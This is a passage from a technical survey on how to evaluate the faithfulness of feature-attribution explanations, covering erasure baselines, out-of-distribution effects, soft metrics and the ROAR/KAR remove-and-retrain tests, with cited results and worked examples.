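| Padding token | A symbol that normally fills unused space | The model rarely has to read it as content |
| Zero vector | A word vector of zeros, plus the position | Corresponds to no word |
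| Blocked attention | Nothing that other tokens can read | Leaves a jump in the positions |
| Infilling | A word that a language model finds likely | May restore the evidence or add new evidence |

If "great" is erased from "The movie is great . I really liked it .", a language model would probably replace it with "good" or "great", because the second sentence is positive. The classifier's confidence would then stay high, and "great" would look unimportant. Replacing it with "terrible" would instead add evidence against the classifier's prediction. Researchers usually average the classifier's output over several replacements, which reduces the effect of any one word but takes much more computation.

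Recent work on large language models has no standard replacement for erased tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, replaces question tokens with the padding token, while *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to tokens rather than deleting them, because deletion would shift positions and require tokenizing the text again. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on this choice, so researchers should compare methods only under identical perturbations.

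*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives an example in which two replacements produce different scores for the same explanation. A model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive, and the rationale is {gorgeous, seductive}. Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which gets 0.72. Filling the gaps with words from other texts produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which gets 0.61. The rationale's sufficiency is therefore 0.06 with deletion and 0.17 with infilling. The two inputs differ only in the filler words "a" and "an", which express no sentiment but make the score almost three times as bad.

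### The out-of-distribution objection

A classifier is usually trained on whole texts, but erasure tests give it texts with many or all of the words missing. Pretraining on masked text helps only to a limited extent. Madsen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that masked language models usually see only 12 or 15 percent of tokens masked during pretraining, and that fine-tuning is likely to undo what they learned about the mask token. Some texts remain ordinary after erasure, as when "I really liked it" becomes "I liked it". How far an erased text departs from the training data therefore depends on which words are erased and what replaces them.

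Training also doesn't determine a model's output for texts unlike those it learned from. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a hypothetical BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output for it depends largely on things like the random starting weights and training settings.

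Suppose a model gives "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If it gives a lone mask token a 0.50 probability of being positive, both words have a leave-one-out importance score of 0.45. Now suppose a second model, trained with another random seed, agrees with the first about every real word but gives the mask token a 0.90 probability of being positive. Its explanations are very different, because "great" now scores 0.05 and "awful" scores 0.85.

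A fall in probability can therefore combine lost evidence with a reaction to unfamiliar input. Let m* be a model that has learned to handle texts with missing words. Comprehensiveness can then be split into two parts:

$$m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j = \underbrace{m(x)_j - m^*(x \setminus r)_j}_{\text{lost evidence}} + \underbrace{m^*(x \setminus r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j}_{\text{unfamiliarity}}$$

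The unfamiliarity term can be positive or negative, so the damage can make an explanation look either better or worse than it should.

Hase and colleagues objected to this framing, which they traced to Sara Hooker and colleagues. They argued that the reason the probability fell is clear for a single trained model, because someone replaced the words and the output changed. Since m* is a different model, the split can't describe m alone. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data to treat as evidence. If the score depends on the random seed, it doesn't mean what people think it means. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. This objection seems stronger to me because it doesn't require knowing what the model would have done with different training.

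### Whether a random baseline cancels the effect

Random erasure also produces strange inputs, so comparing a measure with the random baseline can cancel out the effect of unfamiliarity, but only if targeted and random erasure do the same kind of damage. The same condition applies to Samek and colleagues' image blocks.

The grammatical damage from deleting tokens often depends on which tokens are deleted. Deleting "great" and "liked" from the running example leaves "The movie is . I really it .", which breaks both sentences. Deleting "really" and the last full stop leaves two normal sentences. An importance measure that ranks adjectives and verbs highly may therefore do more grammatical damage than random deletion, and score better because of it. Another measure may rank function words highly, with different effects.

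In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained BERT classifiers to distinguish full texts, highlighted words alone and texts without the highlighted words, and to identify the predicted label that went with each masked text. On film reviews, accuracy was 85.0 percent for random highlights and between 91.2 and 93.7 percent for attention, integrated gradients and LIME. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, random highlights were about as easy to detect as the others. These results show that a network can sometimes distinguish targeted masks more easily than random ones. They are only indirect evidence of strangeness, because highlighted words can also help reveal the label.

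Basu and Chakraborty's experiments test the reply on large language models by comparing each explanation with random ones. They used seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 texts from each of four English datasets. For each text, they kept the 20 percent of tokens that attention or the gradient ranked highest and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that the explanation beat. They did this once by deleting the other tokens and once with "retrieval infill", which replaces them with tokens from other texts after filtering out words that indicate a label.

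| Model, dataset and measure | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB film reviews, attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention narrowly beat the gradient when erased tokens were deleted but lost by 41 points when they were infilled, so the random baseline clearly didn't cancel the effect of the replacement in this case. Most differences were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points on short texts. Changing the replacement moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55 percent line that Basu and Chakraborty use as the threshold for positive evidence of faithfulness.

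Infill isn't necessarily more accurate. The words it inserts may themselves affect the prediction, and the filter can't remove every clue about the label. In e-SNLI, where the model compares two sentences, a random word might also introduce a new contradiction. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. That is reasonable, although the results can also agree because both replacements share a flaw.

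The random baseline is still useful because it reveals failures that raw scores would not. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and measure did worse than random selection. Basu and Chakraborty also erased steps from language models' written reasoning. On one set of commonsense questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got a comprehensiveness score of 0.95, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19 percent of the time, evidently because removing almost any steps did a lot of damage.

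### Five replacements on BERT and RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues tested which replacements kept inputs most similar to a model's training data. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and SNLI, the set of sentence pairs that e-SNLI builds on, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then erased a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens using deletion, the mask token, a zero vector, blocked attention or infilling, and measured how far accuracy fell. Because the same tokens were erased with each method, Hase and colleagues attributed differences in accuracy to the replacement.

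Blocked attention and the mask token preserved accuracy best. The better of the two beat the next-best replacement by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.48 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the zero vector lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did. Hase and colleagues therefore recommended blocked attention or the mask token for models with standard training.

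Infilling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best replacement, even though it produces the most natural text. One reason may be that plausible words can support the wrong class, in which case the loss comes from new evidence rather than unfamiliar input. The comparison was also uneven. For the other replacements, Hase and colleagues erased ten different random selections from each text and took a majority vote, but they used only one selection for infilling because it was so slow. A vote over ten selections gives the model more chances to receive the important words, so infilling may be less bad than it appears.

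These recommendations don't transfer directly to today's large language models. Basu and Chakraborty avoided masking because it led to degenerate outputs in models that generate text from left to right. Blocking attention is possible in such models, but the result depends on how the model handles the gap in positions.

### Training the model to accept erased text

Hase and colleagues' main solution was a change to the model's training that they called counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. This raised accuracy on text with erased tokens by up to 22.9 points for BERT on SNLI. It also removed most of the difference between the four replacements they tried, which didn't include infilling. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

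A review can keep the label "positive" after the words that made it positive are erased. The model is trained on many such fragments with different labels, so the best it can do is estimate how likely each label is, given the words that remain. This gives its output on an erased text a clear meaning. If "The movie is" comes from positive and negative reviews equally often, the output should be about 0.50.

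The training also changed the explanation scores substantially. The table shows BERT's results with blocked attention, in percentage points, for SNLI and for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. "Random search" tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the best-scoring one, so it isn't a random baseline.

| Dataset and method | Sufficiency ↓, standard | Sufficiency ↓, counterfactual | Comprehensiveness ↑, standard | Comprehensiveness ↑, counterfactual |
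|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

LIME stayed ahead of integrated gradients, but on SNLI its lead in sufficiency shrank from 24 points to 6. Part of the original lead apparently came from how the standard model reacted to fragments. The experiment can't show how much, because training changed the explanations as well as the metric, and the new model may also rely on different words.

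The random-search results show how easily a search can exploit a model's response to unfamiliar inputs. When BERT was trained on SNLI in the standard way, the search found fragments that made it slightly more confident than the full text did. After counterfactual training, even the best fragments found lowered its confidence by 15 points. Hase and colleagues argued that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets of tokens that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They also warned against preferring the standard model for its better scores, which partly reflect behavior that nobody intended to teach it.

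Random training masks still don't match the ones that explanations produce. Hase and colleagues used real explanations in the last round of training, but the scores were sometimes close to those of the standard model, which suggested that the model had become less robust to erasure than with random masks. Using real explanations throughout could take up to a thousand times as many runs of the model. Their randomly masked copies also kept at most half of each text, whereas comprehensiveness mostly tests texts that keep more than half. Madsen and colleagues later built masked fine-tuning on the same idea, but varied the masked share from 0 to 100 percent.

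Developers may not be able to retrain a model that is already in use. Basu and Chakraborty argue that these developers need to know whether explanations are faithful to the model as deployed. A test on a retrained model doesn't measure this, even if its result is cleaner.

### Soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to reduce the damage by erasing only part of each token. They also wanted the metrics to use the importance scores themselves. With ordinary erasure, two attribution methods that pick the same top tokens get the same result, even if one gives those tokens nearly equal scores and the other gives one of them a far higher score.

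A model such as BERT represents each token by a vector of numbers. If $x_i$ is this vector and $a_i$ is the token's importance on a scale from 0 to 1, soft erasure gives

$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_{i,d} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Each entry $e_{i,d}$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise, so $q_i$ is the probability of keeping each number. Soft sufficiency uses $q_i = a_i$, and soft comprehensiveness uses $q_i = 1 - a_i$. For a vector of 768 numbers, soft sufficiency keeps about 691 if the importance $a_i$ is 0.9 and about 77 if it is 0.1.

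Zhao and Aletras then replace the erased text in Carton and colleagues' normalized formulas with x′, and use an input of all-zero vectors as the empty text. Higher scores are therefore better for both metrics.

To test the metrics, Zhao and Aletras used "diagnosticity", the share of cases in which a metric scores a real attribution above a random one. They tested five attribution methods on four datasets:

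| Dataset | Comp., hard | Comp., soft | Suff., hard | Suff., soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG-News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better in six of the eight comparisons. (The paper's text lists the exceptions as soft comprehensiveness on AG-News and soft sufficiency on MultiRC, but its tables show soft sufficiency on AG-News and soft comprehensiveness on MultiRC.) However, chance would give a score of 0.5 if there were no ties. On average, soft sufficiency still rated random attributions above real ones, and soft comprehensiveness did only slightly better than chance. The test also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which is what the metrics are supposed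 to measure.

Soft erasure doesn't eliminate unfamiliar inputs either. A vector with half its numbers missing doesn't match any word, and a token with an importance of 0 becomes a zero vector in the sufficiency test. Zero vectors were among the more damaging replacements in Hase and colleagues' experiment.

Huang and Chan (2026) identified a more basic problem in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The average importance score determines how much of the text is kept. If an attribution method gives every token a score of 0.95, soft sufficiency keeps 95 percent of the text and soft comprehensiveness removes 95 percent of it. Both results will probably look excellent, even though identical scores don't show which tokens matter.

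This might explain one of Zhao and Aletras' examples, a news article to which integrated gradients gave fairly even scores. Ordinary comprehensiveness was 0.186 for integrated gradients and 0.194 for random scores, but soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 and 0.003, respectively. Zhao and Aletras saw the larger gap as an advantage of using the whole distribution of scores. The gap could also mean that soft comprehensiveness removed far more of the text for one attribution than for the other.

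Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 average 0.8. If π is 0.5, α is about 3.3 and the scores become 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31. A measure that gives every token 0.95 now gives each one 0.5, so it no longer benefits from its high average. Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for values of π from 0 to 1 and report the area under the resulting curve. In their tests on Llama and Mistral models, no attribution method dominated on corrected soft sufficiency.

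Other papers already use the uncorrected metrics. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for large language models, adds soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency into a single faithfulness score, so a high average attribution score could raise both parts of the sum. Soft and hard metrics can support different conclusions about models. In 2024, Zhao and Aletras found a gap in hard comprehensiveness between French and multilingual models, but it vanished with soft comprehensiveness. In all five languages they tested, the models' soft scores differed by at most about 0.05.

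### High scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed how to raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency without improving the explanations. They put a wrapper around a trained classifier, using the detectors that recognize full and masked texts. When the wrapper detects a full text, it returns the original model's output. When it detects the words highlighted for a label, it gives that label a probability of 1, and when it detects a text without those words, it gives the label a probability of 0.

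For a full text with confidence c, this makes comprehensiveness c, which is the highest possible value. Sufficiency becomes c − 1, the lowest possible. The detector makes some mistakes, so the actual scores fall short of these limits. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the top 10 percent of tokens and obtained these comprehensiveness scores:

| Highlights from | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
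|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 on film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. The paper prints identical figures for random highlights on both datasets, so one set may be a copying error. Sufficiency improved by 0.20 on BoolQ but by only 0.05 on average on film reviews, because the original model was already fairly confident about the reviews when it saw only the highlighted words.

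With the wrapper, random highlights on film reviews scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original model. The metric may correctly describe how the wrapped model responds to erasure, but the wrapper never uses that response when it classifies a normal review. People want to know why the model classified the full text as it did, and the extra comprehensiveness doesn't help explain that.

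Most developers wouldn't build such a wrapper deliberately, but training or selecting models for high faithfulness scores could have the same effect less visibly, since a model can change its behavior on masked text without becoming easier to explain. Counterfactual training makes this harder by teaching the model how to respond to masked text, but Hsia and colleagues argue that fixing the distribution problem doesn't by itself show that a metric is useful.

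They supported this with a second attack, on EVAL-X, which scores highlighted words using a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. They took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the classifier worked. With 100 highlighted words, EVAL-X's model predicted the true label with 92.4 percent accuracy, close to the original classifier's 92.5 percent on full reviews. Highlights that merely repeated the prediction therefore still scored well, even though EVAL-X's model had been trained on masked text.

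## Removing features and retraining the model

Counterfactual training trains a model on partly erased text before anyone tests its explanations. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a more drastic solution for images, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They erased the highest-scoring pixels from every picture in a dataset and trained a new network on what was left. If the new network does badly, the erased pixels probably held information that it couldn't learn from the rest.

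### The procedure

1. Train a network on the original images and record its accuracy on the test set.
2. Use the importance measure to score every pixel of every image in the training and test sets.
3. Choose a percentage t. In each image, replace the t percent of pixels with the highest scores by the channel mean, which is the average red, green and blue value.
4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
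5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new starting weights and average the results. Hooker and colleagues used five runs.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for other values of t. They used 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent.
8. Do the same with pixels chosen at random, and compare the two sets of accuracies.

The lower the accuracy, the better the importance measure. Unlike comprehensiveness, which is computed for one text at a time, ROAR counts correct answers over a whole test set. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR therefore concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones matter to a specific prediction.

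ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 importance measures on three datasets, using five values of t and two versions of the test. This required 540 altered datasets and, with five training runs on each, 2,700 networks. Computing the importance scores adds to the work, because ROAR uses scores for the training images as well as the test images. One of the measures averages integrated gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image, with 25 steps per copy, so it requires 375 gradients per image, or about 500 million for ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

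### The case for retraining

Hooker and colleagues' main evidence comes from erasing pixels at random. ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, classifies 76.68 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the channel mean, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images with 90 percent of their pixels erased reached 63.53 percent.

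The original network lost 76 percentage points of accuracy, but after retraining the loss was only 13 points, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was evidently still there. Without retraining, a test that erases this much can't distinguish good importance measures from bad ones, because almost any erasure ruins the network's accuracy.

Retraining adapts the new network to grey pixels, but it also teaches it to use evidence that the first network may not have used. The other 63 points therefore may not come purely from unfamiliar input. Some of them could reflect information that the first network lost and the new network replaced from another source. The experiment shows that retraining matters a great deal, but it can't separate these two effects.

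### A problem with sixteen features

To check ROAR against a known answer, Hooker and colleagues made up a dataset with 16 features, only four of which are informative. Each data point x and its label y come from the formulas

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here z is the signal, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is separate noise for each feature. All three are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The fixed vectors a and d determine how much signal and shared noise each feature contains. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so the other twelve features contain no signal.

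Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and erased features in the correct order, a random order and the worst order, which starts with the twelve uninformative features. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even in the worst order, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy in the worst order held steady until 75 percent of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to erase.

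A smaller version shows why erasing uninformative features does so much damage. Suppose there are three features, x₁ = z/10 + η, x₂ = η and x₃ = η. A linear model can recover the signal exactly:

$$10x_1 - 5x_2 - 5x_3 = z$$

The second and third features contain no signal, but the model uses them to cancel the noise in the first. Without retraining, replacing x₂ with its mean of zero changes the model's output to z + 5η. The noise is now much larger than the signal, so the output has the right sign only 56 percent of the time. A retrained model can use 10x₁ − 10x₃ instead, which again equals z. In the full problem, the four informative features contain signal and noise in different proportions, so a retrained model can separate signal from noise using only those four.

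ROAR gives the answer Hooker and colleagues wanted, but the example can also be read less favorably. The first model did depend on x₂, and its output went wrong when x₂ was missing. An importance measure that scored x₂ highly would describe that model correctly, yet ROAR would penalize it. The synthetic problem confirms that ROAR identifies features that are informative about the label, which may not be the features a given model uses.

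### Results on photographs

The main experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). Hooker and colleagues started with three basic measures:

- The gradient, which here keeps its sign, unlike the L2 norm used for text.
- Integrated gradients, with a black image as the baseline.
- Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but blocks negative values as they pass back through the network.

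They also combined each of these with three ways of aggregating scores over 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the 15 scores, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before taking the mean, and VarGrad takes their variance. The choice can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four noisy copies, and another has a gradient of 1 in all four. SmoothGrad gives them scores of 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives 9 and 0.

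Two controls didn't depend on the network: the random order and a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges in the picture. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks, in percent, with 90 percent of the pixels erased.

| Ranking used for erasure | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
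| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, gradient | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, integrated gradients | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |

All three basic measures did worse than random erasure and the edge filter. The paper's text says they did worse than random at every value of t, but its full results contain small exceptions. With 10 percent of the pixels erased, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets. On ImageNet, for example, accuracy after retraining was 72.29 percent, compared with 72.65 percent for random erasure.

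SmoothGrad didn't improve the gradient or integrated gradients. On Food 101, erasing the 90 percent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest for the gradient left an accuracy of 83.14 percent, barely below the 84.54 percent for unmodified photographs.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random, though on two of the datasets the lead was clear only when a large share of the pixels was erased. Applied to the gradient on ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared led random by about 3 points with 10 percent of the pixels erased and 52 points with 90 percent erased. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, but they left the reason for future work. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that ROAR favors blurry masks, so part of the lead may come from the shape of the erased area.

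Squaring without averaging ranks features the same way as taking absolute values. It improved the basic measures from worse than random to slightly better than random, but it doesn't explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared.

### Why a measure can do worse than random

The poor results for integrated gradients were awkward because the method has a stronger theoretical justification than most. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) remark that methods with solid theory behind them score relatively low on ROAR and other removal tests. The theory may be irrelevant to what networks do, or the tests may be flawed.

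Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argued for the second explanation. They first reproduced the result with newer networks and smaller images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they erased the 90 percent of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest. A retrained network still got 97.02 percent right, compared with 78.62 percent when the pixels were erased at random and 99.04 percent when the images were left whole. The gradient and SmoothGrad also did worse than random on all three of their datasets.

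They explain that pixels with negative scores rank last, so ROAR leaves them in place. Suppose a vertical stroke appears in 90 of 100 pictures of a 1 and in 60 of 100 pictures of a 7. An image with the stroke then has a 60 percent chance of being a 1. The network treats the stroke as evidence for 1, so it gets a positive score in the 1s and a negative score in the 7s. If ROAR erases the pixels with positive scores, the stroke disappears from every 1 but stays in 60 of the 7s. A retrained network then learns that the stroke always means 7, even though the scores described the original network correctly.

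This fits the effect of squaring in Hooker and colleagues' results, since ranking features by absolute value would erase the stroke from both digits. The problem can also occur in ordinary, well-trained networks. Cai and colleagues show that a feature can get a negative score for a class even if it raises the network's raw output for that class. Classifiers usually convert raw outputs to probabilities that add up to 1, so the feature lowers the class's probability if it raises the raw outputs of other classes by more.

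### Keep And Retrain

Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. Keep And Retrain (KAR) keeps the highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with the channel mean, and trains a new network on the result. Higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. KAR relates to ROAR roughly as sufficiency relates to comprehensiveness, except that KAR and ROAR both train a new network.

They concluded that KAR was a poor way to tell measures apart. On Food 101, accuracy ranged from 67.08 to 83.30 percent across the measures when 10 percent of the pixels were kept, compared with 8.34 to 83.14 percent for ROAR with 90 percent erased. They explained that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding the ones whose loss does the most damage. The images also leave little room for differences under KAR, since a random 10 percent of the pixels already gives 63.60 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Even a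 perfect measure could hardly gain more than 13 points over that, while ROAR leaves more than 60 points in which a good measure can beat random.

Cai and colleagues disputed this conclusion. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad ignore sign when ranking pixels, while the basic measures use it. Signed rankings score worse under ROAR because of the pixels they leave in the image, so comparing the two groups overstates how well ROAR distinguishes between measures.

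Hooker and colleagues' results partly support this. For the three basic measures, which are all signed, accuracies on ImageNet span 3.4 points with KAR and 3.6 points with ROAR at the same levels of erasure as above. On Birdsnap they span 5.1 and 4.2 points. ROAR's advantage disappears among these measures. But the sign can't explain all of that advantage, because accuracies under ROAR also differ greatly between squared scores from one image and SmoothGrad-Squared, neither of which uses the sign.

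A method can also score well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. On Food 101, SmoothGrad with the gradient had the worst ROAR score and the best KAR score. Keeping only its highest-ranked 10 percent of pixels gave an accuracy of 83.30 percent. Keeping only the lowest-ranked 10 percent, as ROAR does when it erases the other 90 percent, gave 83.14 percent. Keeping a random 10 percent gave only about 68 percent.

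A ranking that was only noise would do no better than random at either end. A possible reason for this pattern, based on Cai and colleagues' argument, is that the top of a signed ranking holds strong evidence for the class and the bottom holds strong evidence against it, and a new network can learn from both. The positions of the surviving pixels may also reveal the class, which would inflate both results.

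In Cai and colleagues' experiments, KAR ranked integrated gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the gradient last on all three datasets. They took this as a sign that the test works, because theory predicts the same order. That argument is close to circular, since people run these tests to find out whether the theoretically favored measure is good. Their results with Swin Transformer, a newer type of image classifier, also weaken the argument. Integrated gradients did about as badly there as random scores, which they attributed to a failure of the method.

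### What a change in accuracy shows

Hooker and colleagues say that if accuracy falls further than it does with random erasure, the erased inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This is the strongest conclusion that ROAR supports. If a measure's only inputs are the network and the image, its ranking must come from one or the other, and the Sobel filter, a crude ranking based only on the image, doesn't beat random erasure. So when SmoothGrad-Squared leads by 50 points, its ranking probably uses information from the network about where the evidence is.

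If accuracy doesn't fall, the erased inputs may have been useless to the model, in which case the measure's poor score is correct. Or they may have been useful but redundant, so that the retrained model got the same information from the remaining inputs. In the running example, a classifier retrained without "great" can learn to rely on "liked", and a faithful measure then gets the same result as a useless one.

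Hooker and colleagues expected redundancy to be easy to spot because accuracy would hold steady as t increased, then drop sharply when the last copy of the information was removed. That works in the synthetic problem, where the designers know which features are informative. It's less convincing for photographs, where almost any tenth of the pixels contains enough information and there may be no single point at which the last copy is removed. A sharp drop also doesn't show which copy the original network was using.

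Hooker and colleagues accepted that some models need a different procedure. A decision stump, a very simple classifier, may use one feature and ignore an equally good one. The best possible measure ranks the used feature first, ROAR erases it, and the retrained stump switches to the other feature. Random erasure can therefore appear to do better than this measure. They proposed recomputing the scores after each round of retraining, but considered this unnecessary for deep networks, which allow every feature to contribute.

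That exemption is a problem because a network that can use every feature may still ignore some of them. Cai and colleagues note that training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn all the relevant features or weight them by how informative they are.

### The retrained model is a different model

The most serious objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model rather than the one the explanation describes. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), one reviewer wrote that people use importance scores to learn how their existing model makes decisions, and that ROAR doesn't test whether the scores are faithful to that model. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way of choosing baselines for attribution, similarly describes ROAR more as an indicator of whether a method identifies the dataset's key features.

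The reviewer gave an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits using only pixels planted in the corner of each image. A faithful measure highlights the corner. ROAR erases it, the new network learns to read the digits, and accuracy stays high, so the measure gets a bad score. Another measure highlights both the corner and the digit, even though the original network never used the digit. Erasing both leaves the new network with nothing to learn from, so this measure gets an excellent score.

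Song and colleagues proved a general version of this with two pixels. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of the first. A faithful importance map gives the top rank to whichever pixel the model relies on. If the model relies on the second pixel, ROAR erases that pixel and leaves the label fully visible. If a map instead always ranks the first pixel on top, whatever the model does, ROAR always erases the label. This map scores better than the faithful one, even though it contains no information about the model.

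Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection and acknowledged that the retrained model has the same architecture as the original but isn't the same model. They argued that a large fall in accuracy still very likely reflects what the original model used, and that testing several values of t will expose redundancy.

The first part of the reply is reasonable when the original network uses most of the useful information in the data. This may be roughly true of a well-trained classifier on ordinary photographs, and it makes ROAR a fair way to catch measures that identify almost no useful features. This part of the reply fails when the network relies on a shortcut and ignores other good evidence, as in the corner example. Developers often want explanations because they suspect a shortcut, and ROAR is least reliable in those cases. The second part of the reply requires recognizing redundancy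 from the accuracy curve, which is doubtful for images.

ROAR therefore works better as a test of whether a measure can find the information in a dataset than as a test of faithfulness to one network. Basu and Chakraborty require a test to apply to the model as deployed, which would rule out ROAR.

Cai and colleagues tried to stay closer to the original network by retraining only its last layer. They kept the highest-ranked pixels and froze the other layers, which continue to extract the features that the original network learned. Information that those layers fail to pick up therefore can't improve the test result. The test takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining, because they used 10 percent of the training images and 10 percent of the training time.

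However, less retraining gives the network less opportunity to get used to damaged images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the original network was 94.43 percent accurate. With only 10 percent of the pixels left, these were the accuracies in percent:

| What Cai and colleagues retrained | Random pixels kept | Top pixels by integrated gradients kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from scratch | 63.34 | 83.86 |
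| Whole network, starting from the original weights | 42.17 | 69.99 |
| Last layer only | 19.12 | 31.57 |

The last two rows also used fewer training images, so freezing layers or keeping the old weights doesn't account for all of the decline. Integrated gradients beat random selection each time, but with only the last layer retrained, random selection was just 9 points above guessing. The frozen layers evidently extracted little useful information from such damaged images, and the unfamiliarity that retraining was supposed to remove had largely returned.

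## Redundant evidence and the recursive version of ROAR

When the same evidence appears in more than one place, an importance measure can be right about the original network and still get a bad ROAR score. It can even do worse than a random ranking.

### How a correct ranking fails

Suppose every text in a dataset resembles the ten-token running example, in which leave-one-out gives "great" a score of 0.05 and "liked" a score of 0.04. Masking 10 percent of the tokens removes only "great", and the retrained classifier can still rely on "liked".

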